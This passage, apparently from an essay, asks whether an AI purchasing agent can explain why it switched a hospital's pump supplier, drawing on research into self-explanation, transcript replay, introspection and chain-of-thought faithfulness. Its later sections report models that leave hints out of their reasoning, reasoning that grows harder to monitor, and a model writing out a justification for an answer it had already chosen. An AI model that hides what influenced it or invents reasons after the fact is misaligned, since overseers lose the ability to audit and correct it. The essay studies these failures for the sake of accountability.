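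Later actions can also help reveal the reason. An agent that is checking every layer will probably look at the network next, while one that is following up the error message may not. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, build a method partly on this idea. They break the user's goal into separate requirements. At every step, they check whether the agent's next action treats each requirement as settled, and whether the trace (the recorded sequence of actions and results) contains any evidence that settles it.

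In the pump case, one requirement would be that the replacement pumps arrive before the ward runs out. The agent acted as though they would when it cancelled A's order. If the trace contains a delivery date from B, the agent had some evidence for this. Otherwise, the method flags a mismatch, and the ward learns that the agent assumed the pumps would arrive in time. Human and model judges found explanations built this way more faithful to the trace than those a model gave when simply asked to explain it.

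An account can be faithful to the trace without giving the agent's reason. An agent that chose B for its price would also have had to treat delivery as settled, and so would one that wanted to get away from A's faulty pumps. The method can show what the agent relied on when it switched, but not why it wanted to switch.

### The pump case with numbers

Evidence that doesn't prove a motive can still make it much more likely. Suppose the staff are considering three motives for the switch: B was cheaper, A's pumps had been recalled, or a manager had told the agent to switch. From what they know of the agent and the hospital, they give these motives probabilities of, say, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The standard method is to multiply each motive's starting probability by the chance that the agent would have left this evidence if it had acted on that motive, then rescale the results so that they add up to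 1.

The entries for 09:14 and 09:15 would look the same whichever motive the agent had, so the staff multiply all three probabilities by the same number, and after rescaling they are back at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Adding prices, account names and exact times wouldn't help if those would also be the same under every motive.

Suppose the log also shows that the agent opened the recall notice for A's pumps at 09:12. The staff estimate that the agent would have done this 80% of the time if the recall was its motive, and 10% of the time if it had either of the other motives.

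| Possible motive | Starting probability | Chance of opening the notice | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B was cheaper | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| A's pumps were recalled | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| A manager ordered it | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.31, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. One line in the log has raised the probability that the recall was the motive from 30% to 77%. The result is easier to follow as odds. The staff began with odds of 3 to 7 that the recall was the motive. The new line is eight times as likely if the recall was the motive as if it wasn't, so the odds become 24 to 7.

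The result depends heavily on the agent's habits. If the agent reads safety notices before most purchases, and would have opened this one 60% of the time under either of the other two motives, the probability that the recall was its reason rises only to 36%. The staff can check this by looking at how often the agent opened such notices before ordinary orders. They would find it harder to notice a motive they left off the list. The calculation divides all the probability among the motives it starts with, and B's promise of next-day delivery isn't one of them. If that promise was the agent's real reason, the staff are 77% confident in the wrong motive.

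Even so, this is a reasonable way to infer a motive, because agents often do what they have reason to do. Capraru thinks that would be a staggering coincidence if reasons didn't cause actions. The inference is also good enough to act on. A manager who puts the chance at 77% should not go back to A until somebody has checked whether the recall covers the pumps in order 318.

The 77% measures how confident the staff are that the recall was the reason, not how much weight the agent gave it. The calculation also assumes that the agent had exactly one motive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* describes the problem similarly, saying that we may have many reasons for an action when only one was the reason we acted. But the purchasing agent may have acted on two. The recall might have made it look for another supplier, and price might then have made it choose B over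 C. In that case, "because of the recall" explains why the agent didn't choose A, but not why it chose B.

Even if the recall was the only motive, the agent could have weighed it in different ways. It may have thought that a faulty alarm ruled out A's pumps at any price, or that the fault was minor enough to stay with A if B had charged 5% more. Either way, it would have opened the notice at 09:12 and cancelled at 09:14. The ward would want to know which it was, since an agent that ignores price when patients are at risk needs different correction from one that nearly kept a recalled pump to save money. Shoemaker thinks an answerable agent must be able to compare its reasons in this way.

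### Considering the case afresh

The agent can also look at the two offers again, decide what it would do now and report its reasons, rather than infer its past motive from the evidence. People do this when they forget why they made a decision. A doctor who can't remember why she chose a drug last year can reread the patient's notes, see what she would prescribe and assume that she thought the same then.

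Her assumption is a good one if she still judges such cases as she did then and has the same information. The purchasing agent has good reason to think its judgement is the same, because its weights haven't changed in four days. A doctor's views may drift over a year without her noticing.

The agent is worse off when it comes to information. To repeat its decision, it needs the offers as they stood that morning and must not be influenced by anything it learned later. But by the time the ward asks, its context contains a complaint that B's pumps never came, and perhaps a recall notice. After reading these, it will probably find reasons to distrust B or avoid A, whatever it thought at 09:14. The staff could give a fresh session only the morning's documents, but they would have to know which ones the agent had opened, and the two-line log doesn't show this.

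The agent's judgement may also vary even though its weights are fixed. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) collect evidence that a model can give different outputs for exactly the same input. Removing a comma or asking the model to explain itself can also change its answer. They also question the assumption that two models with the same predictions must have reasoned in the same way. The same doubt applies to one model on two occasions, so if the agent picks B again today, it may have a different reason.

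The hospital could measure part of this instability by giving the agent the same choice 20 times. If the agent picks B 19 times, the original switch was probably no accident. If it picks B 11 times, its latest answer is a poor guide to what it was thinking that morning. Counting choices doesn't identify the reasons for them, so the hospital would also have to change the offers and see whether the agent's choices change as its explanation implies. If the agent says it wanted speed, it should pick B less often when B's delivery date is a week later. Researchers have begun to test models' explanations of themselves in roughly this way.

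### Do a model's explanations predict what it will do?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation, one that reports what produced an answer, should help an observer predict the model's other answers. They gave 18 models short descriptions of cases and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to quit, along with an explanation. They paired each case with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain, for a total of 7,000 pairs. Five other models then tried to predict each model's answer to the second case, once without seeing its explanation of the first answer and once with it.

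The researchers report the gain as a share of the improvement that was possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, which is a gain of 30%. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. These gains are substantial, since explanations that merely sounded good would be unlikely to help so consistently. But most of the error remained, and randomness in the models' answers accounts for only some of it. For one model with a gain of 35.6%, an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%.

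Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five observers. One of these came from GPT-5.2 and concerned a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle would have seemed a reasonable answer to anyone who asked only about the first case, but the second showed that it hadn't decided the choice. The ward has only one order to ask about, so somebody would have to construct a second case to test the reason given for it.

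Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. In every family the models' own explanations were more useful, so they do seem to contain information about the models that others can't get from their answers. But the advantage was small. For the GPT-5 family the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models', and the difference was smaller still in the other four families. An outsider who reached the same verdict could supply about nine-tenths of the benefit. If this carries over to the purchasing agent, most of what it offers when it considers the case afresh is what any competent buyer would say in favour of B.

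All five observers were models, and people seem to benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, then created follow-up questions. Other models wrote some of the follow-ups. The rest were "pragmatic perturbations", controlled edits based on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. An edit might replace a word with a closely related one, change "all" to "some", add a relevant fact or deny an assumption behind the question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?"

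A weaker model judge predicted the answers to the follow-ups correctly about 30 percentage points more often when it had explanations to read, and a stronger judge about 15 points more often. The 28 human participants improved only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of them abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the follow-up. The study was small, and a two-point effect could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss, and it should worry the ward, because staff might feel well informed by the agent's explanation without being able to predict its next order any better.

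Hong and Roth claim only that the explanations can help people predict, not that the explanations were faithful. They also found that explanations written after the answer helped the model judges about as much as step-by-step reasoning did. This is mildly encouraging for an agent that has to explain itself afterwards. But in both studies the model still had the case it was explaining in front of it, and the purchasing agent no longer does.

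### Explanations that keep up with the model

Developers can train models to explain themselves better, but the results raise a further difficulty for questions about what a model did in the past. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to say how its answer would change if one part of the input were missing. The part might be a planted hint in a multiple-choice question, or a statement of the user's role in a request that the model might refuse. They derived the correct explanations from the model's behaviour before training, and penalised it during training for changing that behaviour. The behaviour shifted somewhat anyway, so the explanations it was learning from were partly out of date.

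The trained model mostly described its new behaviour rather than repeating these outdated explanations. The researchers tested it on three tasks. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time. When they removed the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted further and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

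The researchers also copied internal activity from one input to another to see what it affected. In the model trained with the penalty, changes that shifted its answers tended to shift its explanations in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty. This is evidence that the model was using some of the same internal processes to answer and to explain, and not just producing plausible reasons. The training covered one narrow kind of question at a time, so it is unclear whether it would work for an open-ended decision such as choosing a supplier.

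If it did, the hospital would have an agent that gives good explanations of how it makes decisions now. Suppose the developers had updated the model two days after the switch, and the old version favoured fast delivery while the new one favours low prices. If asked about order 318, the new version would consider the two offers and say it chose B to save money. That would accurately describe how the new version buys pumps, but it would not be why the old version bought these. The training makes this error more likely because it teaches the model to match its explanations to its current behaviour.

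The developers could avoid this by keeping the old version and asking it instead. But it too would be explaining how it generally behaves, and it might have behaved differently that morning.

### Fluent self-criticism

The ward's question also comes after things have gone wrong, when an agent is likely to look for fault in what it did. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, studied six models in a similar position. She showed them three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked which was written by a boy of 17, which by a woman of 28 and which by a man of 45. The boy's answer was the most formal and guarded, and several models usually attributed it to one of the adults. In 603 sessions, Lee then told the model who had written each answer and asked what had led it to its choices.

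DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. Of its 114 explanations, 68 used some form of the word "stereotype" and 108 opened by thanking the user. When it saw the answers with no information about where they came from, it was also the least accurate of the six models, matching 23% correctly where guessing would give 33%, and the most confident, reporting an average confidence of 88%. Claude Fable 5, which matched 94% correctly, mentioned stereotypes in 18 of 96 explanations.

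Lee concludes that such explanations are better understood as plausible text than as a readout of how the model reached its judgement. Her results support a weaker conclusion. DeepSeek V4 had more mistakes to explain than the other models, so one would expect more self-criticism from it. Its diagnosis may also have been correct, since it attributed the boy's formal answer to an adult in 38 of 42 sessions, as somebody would who thought that teenagers don't write formally. The study also used only three short texts on one topic, and Lee counted words instead of judging what each explanation meant. The study does show that an articulate confession is no sign of good judgement. If the purchasing agent tells the ward at length that it overlooked the risk of late delivery because the price was low, the ward has learned little about whether it will do better next time, and still doesn't know whether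 price was the reason.

### The agent's policy or its reason that morning

These studies test whether an explanation fits a model's policy, meaning how it behaves across a range of similar cases, but the ward is asking about a single decision. A policy is evidence about a decision that came from it, and we can work out how good that evidence is in the same way as for the line in the log.

Suppose the agent considers the offers and the recall notice afresh and says that it would cancel A's order because of the recall. If it would say this under any of the three motives, because the recall is the best argument it can now see, the staff should keep their estimate that the recall was the reason at 77%. But suppose the hospital has tested the agent on similar orders by removing the recall notice and checking whether its choice changed. The agent cited the recall in 80% of the cases where the notice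 made the difference and in 40% of those where it didn't. Its answer is then twice as likely if the recall was the reason, so the odds rise from 24:7 to 48:7, or about 87%.

So the agent's own reconstruction can add something to the log, but it is only further evidence, and someone has to test how reliable it is. It is most useful when the agent's policy is firm. If the agent cancels recalled equipment in 98 trials out of 100, whatever the price and delivery date, and the log shows that it had read the recall notice, then the recall is very likely why it cancelled. The reconstruction is least useful when the options were close or the agent did something it rarely does. People are especially likely to ask for reasons in the second case, where the agent's usual policy is a poor guide to why it acted.

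For some purposes the policy is what matters. An engineer who wants to stop the agent from cancelling orders too early needs to know what it tends to do, and it makes little difference to her whether order 318 was typical.

The agent could honestly tell the ward, "I opened the recall notice two minutes before I cancelled, and I would cancel for that reason today, so it was probably why I did it." This is more informative than "I don't know" and more candid than presenting the recall as a reason it remembers. If the ward then asks whether it would have kept A's pumps at a lower price, the agent can say what it would do now, but not whether it considered the question that morning.

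## Can replaying the full transcript restore the agent's reason?

Replaying a transcript can bring a language model closer to its earlier internal states than rereading an old diary brings a person to her earlier state of mind. The model computes those states from the text in front of it. If the hospital replays the morning by giving the same model everything it took in and produced, in the same order, the model recomputes nearly the same states it had at 09:14. If those states held the agent's reason, the agent might be able to report it even though nobody wrote it down.

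### How replay works

In most language models, the internal states at each token depend on that token and the ones before it, but not on later ones. The model caches some of these states so it can look back at them as it writes. The cache disappears with the session, but anyone who has the weights and the text can rebuild it. *DiFR* (2025) uses this fact to check whether a company is really running the model it sells. The checker feeds in the prompt and output as one input and gets the model's internal activity at every position. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a similar check that takes a single pass through the text. In *FrontierReplay* (2026), the recomputed states of layers that carry a running memory from token to token matched those of an uninterrupted run bit for bit.

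The transcript shows which tokens the model picked, so a replay doesn't have to repeat the model's random choices. Hindsight doesn't affect the restored states either. If the hospital adds the ward's complaint at the end of the transcript, the states from that morning stay the same, whereas an agent that considers the case afresh has already read the complaint when it reads the offers. Hindsight can still affect the agent's reply, which comes after the complaint.

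The hospital can't use an action log to replay the agent's decision. Software wrote the two entries after the agent had acted, so the model wasn't reading them when it decided. If the hospital feeds them in, it gets the states of a model reading a log. The log also doesn't show which offers and instructions the hospital should feed in instead.

### What has to match

Replay needs the exact text, including the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and formatting, and it is easy to introduce small changes by accident. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that their testing software had inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved conversations. The tags were visible only in the raw requests, but Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned them when judging who had written the messages, and its judgements changed once the researchers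 removed the tags.

To replay the agent's run accurately, the hospital needs to know what was in the context at each step, which may be less than the full transcript. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how the company's interface can clear old tool results and reasoning before a conversation reaches the model, while the developer's copy stays complete. If the interface had cleared A's offer by 09:14, a replay that included it would produce states the agent never had.

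Summaries cause a related problem. When Anthropic's compaction procedure has replaced earlier messages with a summary, the summary and the later messages are enough to restore the states at 09:14. But if the agent settled on B before the summary was written, its reasons may be in messages that were no longer in its context by then.

The hospital may also hold reasoning that it can't read. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) reports that providers keep the model's raw reasoning private but send the customer's software an encrypted copy to return on the next turn. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on newer Claude models this reasoning works only with the exact messages that came before it, only on certain models and sometimes only in one account. If an earlier message has changed, the interface rejects the request or drops the reasoning. The hospital could easily run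 into this when removing personal data from a conversation, because developers must then also remove all the reasoning that follows the data's first appearance. If a patient's name appears at the top of the transcript, deleting it could mean losing the agent's reasoning for the whole morning.

Rounding adds a smaller error. A computer that keeps three significant digits works out 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 as 1.00 if it adds from left to right, and as 1.01 if it adds the two small numbers first. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that services process many customers' requests in batches, and that the size of a batch can change the order of such sums, so the same prompt can give slightly different states on different days. *LLM-42* (2026) describes ways to prevent this. In ordinary use, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen, and that can change the rest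 of the text. But in a replay the transcript fixes the words, so the differences should stay small.

The hospital also needs the same weights. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name without telling anyone. They also retire some models and never release others. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, could not directly repeat one well-known experiment because nobody outside Anthropic has access to the model. A hospital that ran an open model on its own computers could keep a copy of the weights.

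### "Did you mean to say that?"

Restoring the states helps the agent only if they contain something like an intention that the agent can consult. The best evidence that some models can consult such a state comes from a single-word experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the answer himself (a technique called prefilling) with a random word such as "bread". When he then asked the model whether it had meant to say "bread", it usually said the word was an accident.

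The model could have reached this verdict by working out afresh what it would have said, or by drawing on the earlier states in which it had been preparing an answer. To tell which, Lindsey changed the states and left the text alone. He recorded the pattern of internal activity for "bread" and added it to the model's states for the sentence, before the prefilled answer. The model then tended to accept "bread" as what it had meant to say. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the matching concept reduced the model's apologies more than adding an unrelated one, and adding it after the answer had no such effect. So the verdict depended partly on the model's earlier states, which a replay restores.

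Replaying the transcript could help the ward with one of its questions. If the agent typed 318 when it meant 381, a replayed agent might recognise the slip.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, went further by replacing stored states. They asked an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, either to think of a food or to describe haggis, and then to report whether somebody had prefilled the start of its answer. In one test, the model chose its own food, but wrongly reported a prefill after the researchers replaced its stored states for the user's question with those from the haggis question. The replacement caused this error at some point in the answer for all eight topics they tried, which also included sports and philosophers.

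In the opposite test, they asked for any food and began the answer with "Haggis is". The model gave a probability of 56% to 99% that its answer was prefilled, depending on the topic. With the states from the haggis question in place, the probability fell below 1% for four of the five topics and to 16% for the fifth.

The replacement worked even when the researchers made it just before the model gave its verdict. The model evidently compares its answer with its earlier states when someone asks, rather than relying on a judgement it made while answering. This helps the case for replay, because the ward asks its question four days later.

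G. and Lindsey take the results to mean that the states for the question store what the model intends to say. But those states also store the question itself. If the question was a request to describe haggis, the model has good grounds for disowning an answer about pizza, whatever it intended. This simpler explanation accounts for the changes of verdict, but not for why the model disowned "Haggis is" in the first place, since haggis is a good answer to "think of a food". To disown that answer, the model needed some information about what it would have said. Lindsey's own experiment is less open to the objection because he also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to check that the planted concept had not overwritten it.

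### From one word to a morning's work

These tasks are very simple, and Lindsey stresses that models usually fail such tests. The models tested are several generations old, so newer ones may do better. G. and Lindsey didn't test agents, whose transcripts mix their own writing with offers, stock lists and other people's messages.

Wang and colleagues did test longer transcripts, with discouraging results. On simple preference questions, Claude Opus 4.5 never disowned an unaltered answer. But when shown transcripts of coding work, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim work that had succeeded than work that had failed. An agent with this bias might deny having made the switch just because the pumps never came. The hospital could correct it from the log, which shows who cancelled the order.

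An agent can also recognise an action as its own without knowing why it did it. When Claude accepted "bread" as intended, it explained why the word had come to mind, but the explanation was invented, because Lindsey had planted the concept. Similarly, the purchasing agent might correctly say that it meant to cancel order 318 and then make up the reason.

### Noticing something without knowing what it is

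Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this gap with another of Lindsey's experiments, in which the researcher plants a concept in the model and asks whether it detects one and what it is. They used 821 concepts and two large open models. One of the models, Qwen, reported a planted thought 53.9% of the time at the most favourable layer. It named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer, and 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". They conclude that the models detect something unusual without reliably identifying it, and then guess. They compare this with a well-known account of how people explain their own behaviour.

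A purchasing agent with little access to its own reason for switching suppliers would probably name price, and people would probably believe it, because buyers so often switch to save money.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on the other side. The researchers planted a concept only while a Qwen model was storing its states for the first part of a conversation, and removed it before asking about it. The model could therefore detect the concept only from its stored states, as a replayed agent would have to do. At first it detected the concept only 0.3% of the time. After it read a document explaining how a model might detect such things, that rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With the prompt that worked best for identification, the researchers could also recover most of the concepts from the model's preferences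 among nine options, though results ranged from 99.9% accuracy for programming to zero for cats and bread. But the same explanatory document made a Llama model worse at detection, so the hospital couldn't assume that any one way of asking would work for its agent.

Lederman and Mahowald object that planting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it, whether or not the model recognises that it is there. This is a serious objection to calling the result introspection, but it matters less to the ward. If the restored states made the agent more likely to name its real reason, its answer would be useful evidence however it came about. But the agent's states would also reflect everything else it had read that morning, including B's prices, whether or not they influenced the decision.

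Singh and colleagues doubt even that models specifically detect changes to their internal states. They added trials in which they planted nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. The two models that had done well on the original test often reported planted thoughts in these trials too. When they offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't tell the two cases apart. A general sensitivity to anything odd would explain this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows that with several prompts the models raised no false alarms, so detection is more than a readiness to say yes. But it also finds that detecting a planted concept and naming it depend on largely separate mechanisms, which supports Lederman and Mahowald.

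Sensitivity to oddness explains the "bread" experiment less well, because there the planted concept had to match the word. A simpler mechanism might still explain it, since the model could check whether the word fits its earlier states without representing those states as an intention. Singh and colleagues would not count that as introspection in the strong sense. Such a check would be enough to tell a slip from a deliberate cancellation, but not to find out why the agent preferred B. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence that models have special access to their own states as mixed.

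### Explaining as a separate computation

Even a perfect replay may not restore the agent's reason, because a model that explains an earlier answer runs a new computation on the text so far. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that nothing guarantees this computation uses the states that produced the answer. The model may instead compose a plausible story to fit the answer. In the pump case, the model could restore every state from 09:14 and still give an explanation that doesn't use the ones that mattered.

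Eftekharizadeh tested four small models on multiple-choice questions, adding a sentence that said an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This made three of the models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer. He then asked each model to explain its choice, with the question and the expert's opinion still in its context. Three of the four models credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The models had the information that a replay would give the purchasing agent, but their explanations usually left out a major cause of their answers.

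This doesn't prove that the explanations made no use of the expert's opinion, since a model might use it without mentioning it. So he also looked inside the models. In one, he found a pattern of activity that tracked which option the expert had named, and changing it had a clear effect when the model explained itself. But a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect had nothing to do with the expert. A fourth model passed one of his tests, but the comparison was flawed. He leaves open whether the explanations draw on the real cause.

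Some models seem to rely on the same layer to make choices and to describe the preferences behind them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a Qwen model to choose for invented characters with hidden preferences, such as a Gregor Samsa who cares about how noisy washing machines are. They never trained it to describe these preferences. Early in training, its choices matched the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. They then trained further models from these two stages and measured which layers mattered most for each task. In models that described themselves accurately, both choosing and describing relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, describing still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on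 layer 49.

So a model can use the same part to choose and to explain, but it need not, and it may choose well long before it can say how it chooses. A high score for self-description also doesn't prove that a model's explanations reflect how it chose. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers trained models to report their internal signals. The models did so accurately, but often failed tests in which the researchers altered those signals to see whether the reports would change. Including such alterations in the training helped. The hospital would need to run tests of this kind on its own model before relying on a replayed agent's explanations.

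The hospital could also use replay without asking the agent anything. An engineer could stop the replay just before 09:14 and measure how likely the model was to cancel order 318, then delete B's delivery promise and measure again. If the probability fell from 90% to 15%, the promise mattered to that particular decision, not only to the agent's usual buying. If the agent had already written "B is faster" in its reasoning, she would have to delete that too, and the more she changed, the less she would learn about the decision it made that morning. She would also learn only what had influenced the agent, and would still have to judge whether it had treated the promise as a reason.

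### Is it the agent's own answer?

Suppose the replay is accurate, and the agent tells the ward that it switched because B promised next-day delivery. One might object that this answer comes from a new copy, which never bought anything.

But if the ward had asked at 09:16, before the session closed, nobody would have doubted that the agent itself was answering. The replayed copy has the same weights and context as the agent had then, and very nearly the same internal states. The four days in between make no difference to the computation. Replaying the transcript also avoids part of the objection, based on Anscombe and Haase, that an agent reading a record knows its deeds only as a spectator. Another model could read the same transcript, but it would compute different states from it. We should therefore treat the reply as the agent's own, though it is at best as good as the explanation the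 agent would have given at 09:16, which might also have been invented.

When an agent opens the transcript as a file in the middle of today's conversation, it reads its old messages as a document, after other text, so it computes different states from them than it did originally. For a true replay, the harness has to start a separate instance with the transcript at the beginning. If today's agent then passes on what that instance said, it is giving a secondhand report.

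The hospital can also run many replays, and they may disagree. Suppose 14 out of 20 copies give faster delivery as the agent's reason and six give saving money. Each copy has the same claim to speak for the agent, but the agent's reason at 09:14 doesn't depend on which answer is more common. Even if all the copies agreed, they wouldn't independently confirm the reason, because they would share the same faults.

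Some transcripts contain turns from more than one model. Anthropic lets a conversation pass from one Claude model to another and back, and lets another company's model take a turn. If one model compared the suppliers and a different one cancelled the order, the hospital would have to replay each step with the model that took it. It might then have no single instance that could answer for the whole switch of suppliers.

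Some researchers raise a deeper doubt because they see a language model as a simulator that can play many characters and is not identical with any of them. On this view, a replay restores the simulator's states, and the purchasing agent is only a character it was playing. G. and Lindsey argue that training a model to be an assistant changes this. In their tests, trained models were much more certain of the next word when continuing their own text than another model's, and most certain in their usual role as the assistant. This suggests that the assistant is more than one character among many, though the models' familiarity with their own style might explain much of the result.

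The replayed agent can also disavow the switch, with better grounds than an agent that has only the log. But its session will end too, and unless somebody saves what it said, the agent that places tomorrow's orders will have no record of it.

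## Is the reasoning written down at the time the reason acted on?

Suppose the hospital did save the agent's reasoning. At 09:13, a minute before cancelling order 318, the agent wrote: "B can deliver tomorrow and A can't until Friday. The ward has two days' stock. Cancel 318 and order from B." The agent can now read this passage to the ward. Since it wrote the passage before anything went wrong, it can't have invented the reason to excuse the missing pumps.

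The passage could still mislead the ward. The agent may have left out something that influenced its choice, such as B's place at the top of the supplier list. Or the passage may have made no difference, because the agent would have chosen B whatever it had written. Researchers look for omissions by adding an influence to the model's input and checking whether the model mentions it. They test whether the text made a difference by changing it and seeing whether the action changes too.

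### Influences the agent leaves out

In the usual test for omissions, researchers add a hint to a question, as Eftekharizadeh did with the expert's opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably moved it, so a complete account of its reasoning would mention the hint. *CRoS* (2026) uses hints that point to wrong answers, on questions that the model gets right without them. It also leaves the questions open-ended, so that the model is unlikely to hit on the hinted answer by chance. The score is

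$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches where the reasoning credits the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

If a hint changes 50 answers out of 200 and the model credits it in 20 of those, the rate is 40%. The other 150 answers don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them.

When Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The models wrote more on average when they left the hint out, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models with six kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. By a rougher count of keywords, the models acknowledged hints about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% in their replies. A hospital that kept the agent's messages but threw away its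 reasoning would therefore lose most of these acknowledgments.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 60 questions that each model could usually answer. For each model, it compared how often the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint with how often it gave that answer when there was no hint. With simple hints, the first rate was higher by between 3 percentage points (for two open models) and 38 (for GPT-5.5). Other hints had to be worked out, such as an instruction to number the letters from A = 0 and pick the letter (X + D) mod 4, which is (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, or C. With these hints, the gap was never more than 5 points, and models that followed them usually wrote out the calculation.

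Dhoot and Hao acknowledge that the models may have followed the harder hints less often because they couldn't decode them. But the result makes sense if models write down what they have to in order to get an answer. The purchasing agent can favour the first supplier on a list without writing anything, but it may well need to write out several steps to work out whether the ward's stock will last until B delivers. If so, its reasoning is better evidence of how it did that calculation than of why it favoured B.

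The reasoning of more recent models may be harder to read. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a model card according to which GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors', and OpenAI wants auditing methods that go beyond reading it. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes reasons about being graded without putting it into words. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases in which nobody had planted a hint and a model still wrote nothing about important parts of its decision.

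These percentages depend on the scoring method. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

### Does an omission make the stated reason false?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that researchers conclude too much from a model's failure to mention a hint. A model runs many processes at once, so any account of its computation in words has to be selective. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Letting models write more raised the share that mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings. The paper also finds that a hint can change the answer by changing what the model writes, even if the model never mentions it. *Unfaithful chain of thought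 as nudged reasoning* likewise argues that such chains of thought are often not made up to justify a decision already made.

This matters because the ward is asking for the agent's motivating reason, not every cause of the switch. Suppose the agent read B's offer first because B was listed first, then chose B for its delivery date. The passage from 09:13 leaves out a cause but gives the reason correctly. Suppose instead that the agent assumed the hospital preferred the first supplier on the list, and chose B for that reason. Then the passage leaves out the reason. The hint test would count both cases as omissions, so the ward can't tell from a low score which one it is dealing with.

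Sometimes the text shows that the written reasoning is not the reason acted on. Dhoot and Hao quote a passage in which Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the answer is A and then writes, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." It had decided what the biology had to support before citing any. A purchasing agent that wrote "now to justify B" would be equally easy to catch, but it could do the same thing without saying so.

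### Giving an agent someone else's reasoning

Researchers can test whether an action depends on the written reasoning by replacing that reasoning with another text. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) did this in *Computation, Not Memory* with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to move log files into an archive without touching a locked one. A background program occasionally switched a file between locked and unlocked and announced which file, but not whether it was now locked. The agent could work this out only by going back through the history.

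Qwen3-8B aimed 22.8% of its moves and deletions at locked files when it acted without reasoning, and about 2% when it wrote out its reasoning before each command. A row of dots as long as the reasoning brought no such improvement, so the extra length alone didn't explain it.

The researchers then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked. They had the agent reason about each history, then gave it the reasoning it had written for the other. The agent never moved the locked file when it had the reasoning it wrote for that history. With the reasoning from the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104.

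Those counts are high, given that moving the file was only one of several sensible next steps. Even when the file really was unlocked, the same reasoning led the models to move it in only 45 and 41 pairs. So the reasoning led them to move the file about as often when it was false as when it was true. With the reasoning held constant, changing the history changed the outcome in at most two pairs.

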